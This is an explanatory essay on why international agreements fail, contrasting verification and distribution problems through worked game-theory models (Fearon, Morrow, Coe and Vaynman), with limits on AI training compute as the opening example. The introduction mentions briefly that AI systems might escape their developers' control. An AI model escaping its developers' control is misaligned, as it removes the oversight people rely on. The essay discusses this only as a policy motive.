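# Why international cooperation fails: verification problems, unequal gains, and limits on AI training

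## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

States cooperate when they adjust their policies, on arms, trade, pollution or technology, so that each ends up better off than it would by acting alone. No world government can write or enforce their agreements, so states must do both themselves. They often fail, even when every government would prefer some agreement to none. Political scientists offer two main explanations. The first is a verification problem, in which a state cannot learn reliably, or soon enough, whether another state is complying. The second is a distribution problem, in which several agreements would benefit everyone, but each favours a different side and the parties cannot settle on one. Satellites and inspectors can ease doubts about compliance, but they do little when two governments trust each other to keep a treaty and disagree about what it should contain.

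An agreement to limit the training of AI systems could run into either obstacle. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run such systems. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces or further improves an AI model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at full speed for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days), would carry out 10²⁶ FLOP. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and governments might want to limit the largest runs because they fear that the resulting systems could help someone attack computer networks or build weapons, or could escape their developers' control. A government that held back alone might lose the lead to a rival, so it has a reason to seek an agreement. Compute is also easier to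 regulate than ideas or skill, since large runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A typical rule would set a threshold of training compute above which a developer must declare a run, obtain a licence for it or refrain from it.

### Two small games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show the difference between the two problems. In the tables below, state A picks a row and state B picks a column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and all that matters is that higher is better.

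In a Prisoners' Dilemma, the fear is cheating:

| | B limits its missiles | B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits its missiles** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps building** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by building whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and each gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A signed promise does not by itself change these payoffs, so both would still build.

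Inspection can change this if the states meet repeatedly and can respond to what they find. Suppose they face this choice every year with no known end, and each values a payoff next year at nine-tenths of the same payoff this year. Each limits its missiles until it catches the other cheating, then builds every year after that. Steady compliance is then worth 30 to A (3 divided by 0.1). If inspectors discover secret building after one year, cheating brings A 5 once and 1 a year from then on, which is worth 14 in total. If discovery takes seven years, cheating is worth almost 31, so A has a reason to cheat. The detection lag is the time between a violation and the point when the other side can detect it and respond. Inspection works by shortening this lag, and would achieve nothing if B had no way to respond. Verification is only part of the answer to the wider enforcement problem, which is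 that breaking an agreement can benefit a state in the short run.

In a Battle of the Sexes, a game that takes its name from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, the dispute is over which agreement to adopt:

| | B accepts Treaty X | B accepts Treaty Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts Treaty X** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A accepts Treaty Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

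Both states prefer either treaty to none, but A wants X and B wants Y. Suppose they settle on X. B gets 2 and would get 0 if it alone departed from the treaty, so it has no reason to cheat secretly, and A doesn't need to worry that it will. Perfect inspection would not change any of the payoffs in the table.

A side payment, a benefit that one party gives another for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse, might help. If whichever state gets its favourite treaty gives the other 1, both treaties are worth 3 to each side and the states have no reason to quarrel over which to choose. They still have to agree on the size of the payment, so they may haggle over that instead. In the missile game, a side payment can help only if it depends on compliance. An unconditional payment of 2 raises all four of B's payoffs by 2, so building is as tempting as before. If A makes the payment conditional,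 someone has to check whether B has complied.

### Different things under the same words

In this literature, a lack of information can mean two things. A state may not know whether the other side is complying, as in the missile game, or it may not know what terms the other side would accept. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) points out that in bargaining, each side usually has private knowledge of its own "bottom line" and so can bluff. If A would settle for Treaty Y, it has an incentive to claim that it will accept only Treaty X, and inspecting missile sites can't reveal the bluff. This second kind of uncertainty makes the distribution problem worse and is unrelated to cheating.

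States may also be unsure how the world works, such as how much damage a pollutant does or how dangerous a technology is. Research can reduce that uncertainty, and sometimes it is what makes states want an agreement. Fearon suggests that new ideas or firmer scientific knowledge may have led governments to see gains from cooperation in cases such as the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. But disagreement over terms can make it harder for states to pool what they know. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, concluded from a formal model that problems of distribution and of information interfere with each other, so that an arrangement can deal with one but not both. A plausible reason is that a state that prefers a particular treaty has an incentive to report whatever evidence supports that treaty.

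"Distribution" can also mean two things. A dispute may be only about who gets the better terms, as in the treaty game, or it may be about relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's. Relative gains matter when the rival could later use its larger share as power. Under Treaty X, A gets 4 and B gets 2, so B is better off than with no treaty. But if A can turn its extra 2 into military or economic strength and later use it to take 3 from B, B ends up at −1. B will then refuse the treaty, even though it would benefit today.

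Fearon sees this as a commitment problem, because A cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later advantage. Threats of retaliation may not solve it, since the shift in power can weaken them. But he narrows the argument considerably by adding that relative gains block an agreement only if the states also cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the existing balance between them. Their inability to do so needs explaining, and one possible reason is an ordinary dispute over terms.

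### From cheating to terms

The modern debate started closer to the verification side. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, asked why states build regimes when they could strike individual deals as needed. Regimes are lasting sets of principles, rules and procedures that govern an area such as trade. He borrowed his answer from the economics of market failure, in which rational parties pass up deals that would benefit all of them because institutions are deficient. The economist Ronald Coase had shown that independent parties can bargain to an efficient result if they have a legal framework that assigns liability, perfect information and costless transactions. States lack all three, and regimes are useful to the extent that they partly substitute for them.

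Keohane gave particular weight to information, which here covers both the value of a deal and the honesty of a partner. A buyer who cannot judge the quality of a used car may walk away from a sale that would have suited both sides, and a government may avoid a partner that knows more than it does or that might not keep its word. Fearon summarises Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) as arguing that regimes make it easier for states to monitor each other's behaviour and build reputations. Keohane also considered distribution. The 1982 article recognises that states with a common interest in agreement often prefer different agreements, and it argues that regimes can ease side payments because they bring negotiators together over a set of issues at once.

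Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished the two games more sharply. In his terms, states in a Prisoners' Dilemma have a common interest in reaching an outcome that independent choices will not produce. They need "collaboration", with formal rules, monitoring for cheating and a way to ensure compliance. In other situations, states share only an aversion to a particular outcome. They need "coordination", which a self-enforcing convention can provide. His later book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) reprints the argument with slight changes and puts the SALT arms agreements and the International Coffee Agreement in the first group. The rule that flight control centres must have English-speakers on duty belongs in the second, since a pilot and a controller both lose if they cannot understand each other.

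Coordination is easy when nobody minds which convention prevails, but hard when each side prefers a different one. Krasner (1991) focused on the hard case in *Global Communications and National Power*, using the idea of the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements from which no party can gain further unless another loses. Treaties X and Y both lie on it. He argued that states in global communications had disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, rather than being stuck with outcomes that better institutions could improve for everyone, and that relative power had mostly decided which point they reached. Where power was very unequal and the states shared no basic principles, as in radio broadcasting and remote sensing, the stronger states did as they pleased and no regime formed. Where power was more even and the states had something to coordinate, they built regimes, then fought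 over the rules when new technologies changed what each state could do.

It is doubtful how far this applies beyond communications. Anyone with a receiver can hear a station broadcasting on someone else's frequency, so secret cheating was unlikely to be the main difficulty there, but it could easily be the main difficulty with missiles. The radio spectrum also shows how hard it can be to classify a dispute, since the subject of a treaty does not determine which game its parties are playing. As the band filled up, newer states demanded a larger share. *Why Nations Cooperate* treats this as a change in the kind of problem, because some states now preferred a jammed frequency to none and wanted planned allocation instead of first come, first served. Krasner treats the contest as a distributional conflict.

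Fearon objected to choosing between the two explanations. Nearly every treaty requires states to agree on terms and then keep them, and he modeled this sequence formally. His objection seems right, and it changes the question from which problem exists to which one is stopping a particular agreement.

### When no agreement would benefit both sides

Both explanations assume that some agreement exists that all the necessary parties would prefer to no agreement. Keohane states this as a condition of his theory, and it may not hold. Suppose that, in the missile game, each state values its own arsenal so highly that each gets 3 if both build and only 1 if both refrain. Game theorists call this Deadlock. There is no failure to explain, because both states prefer having no agreement. Side payments would not help either, because the two states together get 2 with the agreement and 6 without it.

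The boundary is less clear when only one side would lose. If A would gain 6 from an agreement and B would lose 1, A could pay B 2 and both would gain. The case counts as a distribution problem if such payments are feasible and as a missing mutual interest if they are not. Payments like this are often not feasible among states.

An extreme concern with relative gains also rules out agreement. Suppose A and B care only about how far ahead of each other they are. Each treaty in the table above leaves one of them 2 behind, while having no treaty leaves them level, so one state will always refuse. *Why Nations Cooperate* argues more generally that a state trying to maximise the difference between its own return and another's turns the situation into pure conflict.

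### What one should observe

A useful way to compare the explanations is to ask what would happen if one obstacle went away and everything else stayed the same.

| If the obstacle is ... | Negotiators mainly argue about | Better monitoring | Side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| verification | access, inspection, what counts as a violation | makes new agreements possible | do little unless tied to proven compliance |
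| distribution | levels, exemptions, who concedes | changes little | help, once the parties agree on the amount |
| no mutual interest | almost anything | changes nothing | fail, unless one side's gain exceeds the other's loss |

What negotiators argue about is the easiest evidence to observe, but probably the least reliable. A government that dislikes the terms can object to the inspection arrangements instead, because that sounds better in public. Fearon thinks the American military often did this during the SALT I talks. A government that doesn't want a treaty can also keep negotiating to satisfy public opinion. And a dispute over inspection can itself be about distribution, if one side would have to reveal much more than the other.

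A selection effect also distorts the evidence, because the cases one can observe are not a random sample. Fearon notes that states have no incentive to negotiate seriously if they expect every possible deal to be unenforceable. The worst verification problems may therefore leave no serious negotiations to study, and disputes over terms will look like the main obstacle in the talks that do take place. He proposes looking at whole issue areas instead of negotiations. He also suggests asking whether leaders believed they were giving up large benefits for lack of enforcement, and whether they were looking for ways to improve it. Leaders caught in a real Prisoners' Dilemma should be unhappy about it, so if they show little interest in better monitoring even when someone offers it, that counts against the verification explanation.

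How states break agreements also helps tell the two explanations apart. A violator in the missile game gains by hiding what it does. Hiding a departure is pointless in the treaty game, and *Why Nations Cooperate* describes departures there as public attempts, made at some loss, to force the other side to accept a different arrangement.

Changes in monitoring technology probably offer the best evidence, since they can happen for reasons unrelated to the talks. If a new satellite makes violations visible and the parties soon sign a treaty on terms proposed years earlier, verification was very likely the obstacle. If they keep arguing about numbers, verification was not the only obstacle. A move from no serious talks to long talks about terms would suggest that the states had faced both problems, and that the dispute over terms stayed hidden until cheating became easier to detect.

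## A model of bargaining followed by enforcement

In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma under the one they chose. The two phases affect each other because states bargain differently over a deal they expect to last than over one they expect to collapse.

### The set-up

Suppose cooperation produces a benefit worth 1 a year. A deal gives state 1 a share z, between 0 and 1, and gives state 2 the rest, 1 − z. Only two deals are available, x and y, and x is larger than y, so state 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y. In Fearon's illustration, x is a trade deal in which state 2 lowers its barriers to a product that comes mainly from state 1, and y is the same deal without that concession.

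Once the states have adopted a deal, their yearly payoffs are:

| | State 2 complies | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 complies** | z, 1 − z | −b, a |
| **State 1 cheats** | a, −b | −c₁, −c₂ |

While one state cheats and the other complies, the cheater gets *a* and the victim loses *b*. Cheating is tempting under any deal because *a* is larger than 1, and *b* is larger than *a*. If both cheat, cooperation has broken down and they lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year, both smaller than *b*. They lose the same amounts while they bargain, because they have no agreement then either. The state that loses less without a deal is, in this sense, the more powerful one on the issue.

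The discount rate, r, measures how quickly future payoffs lose value. At r = 0.1, a payoff a year away counts for about 90 percent of the same payoff today, and at r = 0.02, about 98 percent. A state with a low r gives more weight to later payoffs, which is called having a long shadow of the future. The detection lag, Δ, is the time in years between cheating and its detection, and if it were zero, nobody could gain by cheating.

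### When a deal will hold

Fearon assumes, as in the missile game, that cooperation ends permanently once either state detects cheating. He chose this harsh punishment for convenience and reports that no substantive result depends on it.

Take a state whose share of the benefit is s, which means z for state 1 and 1 − z for state 2. Complying for ever is worth s/r. Cheating brings the state a each year until the lag runs out, then costs it c each year for ever, which is worth

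[a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c·e^(−rΔ)] / r.

The state complies if s/r is at least as large as this. Multiplying both sides by r and rearranging gives (a + c)·e^(−rΔ) ≥ a − s, and taking logarithms gives the enforcement condition:

**rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − s)]**

It must hold for both states. If their costs are equal, the one with the smaller share is the one to worry about.

Let a = 2, c = 0.5 for both states and r = 0.1. Under an even split, the right-hand side is ln(2.5/1.5), or about 0.51, so both states comply if the detection lag is no longer than 5.1 years. Under an 80/20 split, the state with 80 percent complies with a lag of up to 7.3 years, but for the state with 20 percent the right-hand side is ln(2.5/1.8), or about 0.33, so it cheats if the lag is longer than 3.3 years. If inspectors need four years to find a violation, both states would therefore comply with an even split, but the state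 with 20 percent would cheat on an 80/20 split. Unequal terms need faster detection because the state with the worse terms loses less when the deal breaks down.

A greater loss from having no deal can offset this. If c is 1 instead of 0.5 for the state with 20 percent, it will tolerate a lag of 5.1 years. A weak state can thus credibly accept lopsided terms that a stronger state would break. Fearon adds that when a state is powerful enough, the only enforceable deals may be those that favour it, and therefore the only ones worth negotiating.

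The discount rate and the lag enter the condition only as a product, so halving the lag helps enforcement as much as halving the discount rate. But the two variables have quite different effects on bargaining.

### How long the states hold out

If both deals would hold, each state must decide how long to insist on the one it prefers before conceding. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. A state that outlasts the other gains (x − y)/r, the value of receiving the yearly difference between the deals for ever. In each year of delay, state 1 forgoes the y it could have had by conceding and also loses c₁, for a total loss of y + c₁. State 2 loses 1 − x + c₂ a year.

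Neither state knows exactly when the other will give in. In an equilibrium with a real chance of delay, each must be indifferent between conceding now and waiting a moment longer. State 1 is indifferent when the chance that state 2 concedes in the next moment, multiplied by the prize, equals the price of waiting through that moment. State 2 must therefore concede at a rate of r(y + c₁)/(x − y) a year. By the same reasoning, state 1 concedes at a rate of r(1 − x + c₂)/(x − y). The talks end when either concedes, so the expected delay is 1 divided by the sum of the two rates:

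**Expected delay = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])**

With x = 1, y = 0 and both costs equal to 5, the average delay is 1 year at r = 0.1 and 5 years at r = 0.02. When the average is 1 year, the states have about a 63 percent chance of agreeing within the first year. The formula gives the delay in the slowest equilibria. In others, one state may concede at the start, which shortens the average delay.

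A patient state is therefore less likely to cheat, because it cares more about losing future cooperation. At r = 0.02, the 80/20 split from the earlier example can be enforced with a detection lag of up to about 16 years, instead of 3.3. But patience also gives a state more reason to hold out for better terms, because it places more value on the years it would enjoy them and loses little by conceding next year instead of today. The detection lag doesn't appear in the delay formula, so faster detection helps enforcement without making states hold out longer over a given pair of deals.

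The formula implies that the states wait five times as long when r is five times smaller, but they also mind each year of waiting much less. In the example with costs of 5, holding out destroys one-eleventh of their gain from having an agreement rather than none, at either discount rate. The extra years matter more to people who suffer from the lack of an agreement and whose losses the negotiators ignore.

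How long states hold out depends on the stakes as well as on their patience. They settle sooner when the two deals are close together, when the harm from having no agreement is large compared with the difference between the deals, or when the gains from cooperating will soon disappear. Central banks that want to steady a currency this month have little reason to bargain for long. A border settlement may last for generations, so states have more reason to hold out. Fearon cites the dispute between Russia and Japan over the Kuril islands, in which both countries have lost trade and investment. These comparisons fit the model, but they are rough because he had no good measure of leaders' discount rates. He also acknowledges that talks drag on because the subject is complicated, the science is in dispute or governments need time to build support at home.

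The longer states expect a regime to govern their relations, the harder they may fight over its rules, so a strong regime may be more difficult to create than a weak one. In talks among many states, a partial remedy is for the others to go ahead without a state that holds out. The risk of being left out makes future gains less certain for the holdout and so works like a higher discount rate. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany threatened to form a free trade area between themselves. Such a threat does not work against a state whose participation is essential.

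### What private information about costs adds

So far each state has known the other's costs, and this produces an odd result. State 2 has to concede at the rate that keeps state 1 indifferent, so that rate depends on state 1's costs. If x = 1, y = 0, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, state 1 gets its way only a quarter of the time, although delay hurts it less. Real negotiations seem unlikely to work like this.

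Fearon's second version is more plausible. Each state knows its own cost, but knows only that the other's lies somewhere between 1 and 2, with every value equally likely. With x = 1 and y = 0, a state with cost c holds out until

t(c) = (1/r)·ln[c / (2(c − 1))].

At r = 0.1, a state with a cost of 2 concedes at once, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about 4 years, and one with a cost of 1.1 holds out for about 17. The state with the lower cost now wins, which supports Krasner's claim that power settles disputes over terms. Delay also lets a state show that its costs are low. Any government can claim that it would be comfortable without a deal, so its rival has little reason to believe the claim. Holding out for years is more convincing, because a state with high costs would concede sooner.

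The expected delay still rises in proportion to 1/r. Fearon gives it as (ln 8 − 1)/r, or roughly 11 years at r = 0.1, but this appears to be the average time that the more stubborn state would be willing to wait. The talks end as soon as the less stubborn state concedes, which by his formula for t(c) takes (1 − ln 2)/r on average, or about 3 years. The difference does not affect his argument about patience, but it suggests that private information adds little to the length of the dispute in this example, though it changes which state wins and why either would wait. Two states that knew each other's costs to be 1.5 would also take about 3 years on average.

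### Why the talks we observe are a biased sample

The enforcement condition also determines which disputes happen. If neither deal would hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously, and one could even concede everything because it does not intend to comply. If only one deal would hold, there is nothing to bargain over, and in an efficient equilibrium the state that dislikes it concedes immediately. A long dispute over terms therefore requires at least two enforceable deals. The selection effect arises because the states that negotiate seriously are mostly those that already expect to be able to detect and punish cheating.

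One can take the example a step further than Fearon does. Keep a = 2, c = 0.5 and r = 0.1, and suppose that each state holds out for the most favourable split that both would keep. The detection lag then determines both whether the states can agree and how far apart their demands are:

| Detection lag | State 1's share in the splits that both would keep | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | none | no serious talks |
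| 5 years | 48 to 52 percent | about 2 months |
| 4 years | 32 to 68 percent | 2.1 years |
| 3 years | 15 to 85 percent | 5.4 years |
| 2 years | any | 10 years |

Cutting the lag from six years to five makes an agreement possible, and the states reach it quickly because only nearly equal terms are enforceable. Cutting it further makes lopsided deals enforceable too, so the states have more to dispute. Better monitoring can therefore replace a verification problem with a distribution problem. The numbers overstate this effect because they are calculated for the slowest equilibrium, with states making the most extreme demands they can. Even so, someone who saw only the last three rows would wrongly conclude that monitoring had never been the difficulty.

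When monitoring looks hopeless, Fearon expects governments to discuss how to make it work, sign vague commitments for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The selection effect can also shape the content of the agreements states reach. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom have argued that states may promise only as much as they expect to enforce.

Fearon proposed two remedies. The first was to sample whole issue areas, so that years without serious talks also count as evidence. The second was to ask whether leaders sought better monitoring. He applied both to the early Cold War and concluded that disagreement over terms had been a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of monitoring.

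Both remedies help, but neither removes the problem. A researcher who samples an issue area still has to judge whether an agreement would have benefited both sides in the years when nobody discussed one. The search for better monitoring is also an imperfect sign of what leaders want, because leaders who want an agreement may give up the search if they think no available technology could detect cheating. They will then look much like leaders who never wanted an agreement. Evidence from private discussions would help tell the two groups apart.

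### What happens with more than two deals

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the states have only two deals to choose from. Real negotiators can usually agree on something in between. If each state knows the other's payoffs and can propose any division, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement at any discount rate. Patience would then help enforcement without hindering bargaining.

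Fearon replies that private information can bring the delay back, although he concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer. The Coase conjecture holds instead that agreement becomes immediate as the discount rate approaches zero. Theorists have shown that this holds when one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them. Few negotiations between states meet those conditions. When both sides can make offers and either or both have private information, delay grows without limit in some equilibria as the discount rate approaches zero, but not in others.

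The long delays arise for much the same reason as before. A state that needs good terms proves it by waiting, and if waiting does it little harm, it has to wait longer to be convincing. Fearon puts most weight on a result by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul. They showed that when bargainers are unsure of each other's strategies, bargaining becomes a war of attrition as the time between offers shrinks, under almost any rules about who may propose what. Fearon also argues, more practically, that a government may have only a few proposals it can realistically make, because every new offer may need the approval of ministries and interest groups at home.

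This seems enough to show that states may hold out even when compromises exist. It does not show that greater patience usually prolongs talks, so his claim is best read as describing a possibility.

States may also limit the choice of deals deliberately. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) modeled states that contribute repeatedly to a shared good, and assumed that every contributor must make the same effort. They argue that agreements nearly always set contributions by general rules, such as equal percentage cuts in tariffs, and conjecture that states prefer such rules because they reduce wasteful bargaining over individual quotas. Because they built proportional rules into the model, it cannot test this conjecture. Their discussion of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change suggests that general rules may only shift the dispute to other terms. Governments there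 argued over which reference year post-Communist countries could use and how much credit to give for forests, and ended up with quite different national targets.

Stone and colleagues treat an institution as an investment that speeds up the whole game, so that states identify violations, settle disputes and organise sanctions sooner. This affects enforcement in the same way as shortening Fearon's detection lag, but for many states at once.

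### Later work on patience and delay

Fearon gives both states the same discount rate. Blaydes (2004) used a simpler version of Fearon's model in *Rewarding Impatience* to study states with different rates, and found that impatience can be an advantage in bargaining. The enforcement condition suggests why. With a lag of four years and the other numbers as before, a state with a discount rate of 0.1 will keep any deal that gives it at least 32 percent, while a state with a rate of 0.13 needs at least 51 percent. The less patient state would cheat on an even split, so its rival gains nothing by insisting on one.

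Blaydes applied the idea to OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and argued that the cartel lets relatively poor, populous or unstable members overproduce. The statistical evidence for this argument is weaker than the theory. *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'* (Goodrich 2006) identified computer-related errors in Blaydes's article, corrected them and added further controls. *'Rewarding Impatience' Revisited* (Blaydes 2006) restated the theoretical argument in response.

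Other models produce delay or waste for different reasons. In Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future*, parties repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. The model predicts less efficient outcomes when the parties are more likely to meet again, even if nobody is holding out for a better deal. A party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep accepting today's terms, and a longer future makes this commitment problem worse.

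Parties may also delay agreement because they are optimistic about their future bargaining power. Simsek and Yildiz (2014) showed in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* that such parties may wait until just before a deadline to agree, and that optimism before an election has a similar effect. A stalemate that ends at the last minute is therefore weak evidence for Fearon's mechanism in particular, since both mechanisms would produce some delay.

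A more direct test compares agreements that states expect to last for different lengths of time. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) made this comparison in a random sample of agreements from different issue areas, and found that those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Fearon's model predicts this result, and the sample covers a much wider range of issues than his arms and trade cases. But negotiators choose the duration themselves, and they may prefer a fixed term for simpler subjects that would have taken less time anyway. The sample also includes only agreements that states concluded, so it leaves out talks in which they held out until negotiations failed and issues on which they never expected to be able to enforce a deal.

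## Models in which giving information costs the giver

In Fearon's model, states learn of cheating after a fixed lag and lose nothing by being watched. In practice, governments often depend on each other for information, and sharing it may hurt the government that provides it. An honest report may lead to a deal that suits the other side better, and a visit by inspectors may help an enemy plan an attack.

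### Evidence that affects the choice of deal

Morrow studied honest reporting in a game where two states each choose between two moves and gain most by choosing the same one. The states are unsure whether they are playing the Battle of the Sexes or a "both-prefer" game, in which both prefer to coordinate on the same move. Each state has some private evidence about which game it is in and, before it moves, can send nonbinding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Neither game gives a state a reason to cheat, so monitoring and punishment play no part.

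A simpler example than Morrow's shows the difficulty. Two states must adopt either Treaty X or Treaty Y, and Y may have a flaw that makes it worse for everyone. State 1's payoff comes first:

| | Treaty X | Treaty Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Y is flawed** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Y is sound** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |

Only state 1 knows whether Y is flawed, and state 2 thinks the chances are even. They might agree to adopt X if state 1 reports a flaw and to toss a coin between X and Y if it doesn't. If state 1 reported honestly, each state would get 3.5 on average. But when Y is sound, state 1 expects 3 from the coin toss and gets 4 by reporting a flaw. It therefore reports a flaw every time, so state 2 learns nothing from the report.

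They could instead toss the coin whatever state 1 says. Neither side then has an advantage in a dispute, and state 1 has no reason to lie, but they adopt a flawed treaty a quarter of the time. Or they could always adopt X, which avoids the flaw but means that state 2 loses every dispute. Reports are useful only if they influence the choice, but then a state with a stake in the choice has a reason to distort them. This is the intuition behind Morrow's conclusion that no arrangement can solve both the informational and the distributional problem.

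Two states can coordinate by letting one of them lead and pick the move. The other follows because it would do worse by moving differently. This kind of solution always exists in Morrow's model, and it works even if the states never expect to meet again. But the follower may withhold its evidence, since the leader could use it to exploit the follower.

The conclusion depends on messages being free to send and impossible to check. If state 2's own scientists could examine Treaty Y, state 1's lie would fail. Morrow's example of a regime that helped states share information was the Med Plan, an effort to reduce pollution in the Mediterranean. A network of scientists from different countries kept governments informed.

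States can also spend resources to make their claims credible. In *International Coordination and the Informational Rationale for Delegation*, Awad and Riquelme (2022) modeled two countries that each want a policy that suits conditions at home and matches the other's policy. Each can spend resources to show how strong its preferences are. In the equilibrium Awad and Riquelme study, this spending fully reveals both countries' preferences, whether the countries set their own policies or let an international organisation set them.

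The organisation achieves more coordination, but it also responds more to what countries claim about themselves, so they waste more resources on convincing it. When there is too much uncertainty about preferences, the waste exceeds the gain and the countries do better without the organisation. This softens Morrow's conclusion, since states can sometimes have both honest information and a coordinated policy, though the benefit may not justify the waste.

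### Claims of weakness

Side payments are the usual remedy for a dispute over terms, but the prospect of receiving one can encourage states to lie. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, studied what happens when a state has private information about its outside option, meaning what it would have if cooperation broke down.

In his model, two states can choose shallow or deep cooperation. Deep cooperation, such as tariff cuts that destroy entire industries, produces larger gains but is hard to reverse. It greatly weakens the outside options of "vulnerable" states but only slightly weakens those of "nonvulnerable" ones. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. After the states commit, they learn each other's types and bargain over the gains. Each receives the value of its outside option plus half the amount by which the value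 of cooperation exceeds the two outside options combined.

Suppose that deep cooperation produces 2 in total, and that a later breakdown would leave a nonvulnerable state at −1 and a vulnerable state at −4, compared with 0 if they had never cooperated. If one state of each type cooperate, their total is 2, which is 7 more than the −5 they would have after a breakdown. Each state gets its breakdown payoff plus half of that difference, so the nonvulnerable state ends up with 2.5 and the vulnerable state with −0.5. The vulnerable state would refuse, even though cooperation would gain the two states 2 in total. If both types were known, the nonvulnerable state could pay the vulnerable state 0.5 in advance and still keep 2.

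When types are private, a nonvulnerable state gains by claiming to be vulnerable, whatever its partner's type. If the partner is vulnerable, neither pays, and the liar keeps 2.5 instead of 2. If the partner is nonvulnerable and admits it, the liar collects 0.5 on top of the 1 it would have received anyway. No state would therefore admit to being nonvulnerable, and the compensation scheme fails. This would happen even if the gains were more than enough to compensate the loser and the agreement were perfectly enforceable.

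Urpelainen finds that states of different types can share information honestly only if they then settle for shallow cooperation. Sometimes the vulnerable state must even pay the other state for admitting its type. A negotiating forum can also do harm. If vulnerable states are common and have little to lose, all states may be willing to cooperate deeply without knowing each other's types. Once a forum reveals the types, states of different types cooperate only shallowly with each other.

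His defence example is a European fighter aircraft project that France and West Germany discussed between 1983 and 1985. West Germany wanted an equal partnership. France would not agree without a substantial side payment, partly because it feared that West German industry would learn enough to compete with it in export markets. The case fits the general worry about outside options, but it doesn't show that either government lied about its own.

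The available remedies are limited. A vulnerable state could prove its weakness by doing something that a stronger state would find too damaging, but stronger states usually find it easier to adjust their policies, so such actions are hard to find. States could also hand the policy to an international organisation, which would prevent later renegotiation. This works for a shared aid budget but much less well for tariffs, because governments still have to carry out the cuts themselves.

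### An arming state and a monitoring state

Morrow and Urpelainen deal with information about which agreement to choose, while Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) deals with information about compliance. Building weapons is a costly way to improve a state's bargaining position. Two states could save the cost by agreeing at the outset to the settlement that an arms race would produce, but they rarely do, and Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why.

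In the model, a monitoring state, A, and an arming state, B, disagree over issues worth 1 in total each period. A payoff next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, so the issues are worth 1/(1 − δ) over the whole future.

At the start of each period, A either makes an offer or takes a costly action against B. The action may be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up, and it ends the game. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can invest in arms at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and everyone sees any success at once. If it fails, B can try again next period.

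An investment that has not yet succeeded is harder to detect. If B is closed, A detects it with probability τ_c. A then has only unilateral monitoring, such as spies, intercepted communications and satellite images, which doesn't need B's help. If B is open, A also has cooperative monitoring, such as inspections or data that B provides, and detects the investment with a higher probability, τ_o. A never receives a false alarm.

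If B has succeeded in arming, its prospects in a conflict improve and A's worsen. B's openness may have the opposite effect, since inspectors can learn where to strike, recruit informants or help organise a coup.

Without a deal, A offers B only the least B would accept. New weapons would raise that minimum, so B invests in them whenever the expected improvement exceeds the cost. A then either tolerates the arming or resorts to conflict. B also stays closed to avoid giving A an advantage in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide its investment because, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix, everyone knows that B will arm if no deal restrains it.

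### A deal without inspectors

In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, B promises not to arm and A rewards it with better terms, relying only on unilateral monitoring. Let S be the surplus, the total value that the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict. Let G be the cheating gain, which is how much better off B would be after arming successfully than after being caught and punished. A closed deal is possible if and only if

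**δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success multiplied by the discounted gain, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the most B can lose by cheating. B loses its reward if the investment succeeds, because A then knows what B did, or if the investment fails and A detects it. The reward cannot exceed S, because above that A would do better to abandon the deal.

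Take δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and k = 0.1, so the disputed issues are worth 10 over the whole future. Suppose a conflict now would leave A with 8 and B with 1, and successful arming would raise B's value to 5. The cheating gain is then 4, and B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.26. Without a deal, A would choose conflict, because tolerating B's arming would leave A with about 7.6. Conflict destroys 1 of the 10, so the surplus from a deal is 1.

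The condition becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ_c) ≥ 0.26, which requires a detection probability of about 0.21 in each period. B would need ten attempts on average to succeed, so if it kept trying, A would catch it first about two times in three.

Suppose that conflict would destroy only 0.4, because A would come out of it with 8.6. B's temptation is the same, but the largest possible reward for compliance is smaller, so the required detection probability rises to about 0.69. A larger reward can therefore substitute for monitoring. Other things equal, deals to avoid a very expensive arms race or a destructive war should be easier to verify adequately, because both sides have more to lose if the deal collapses.

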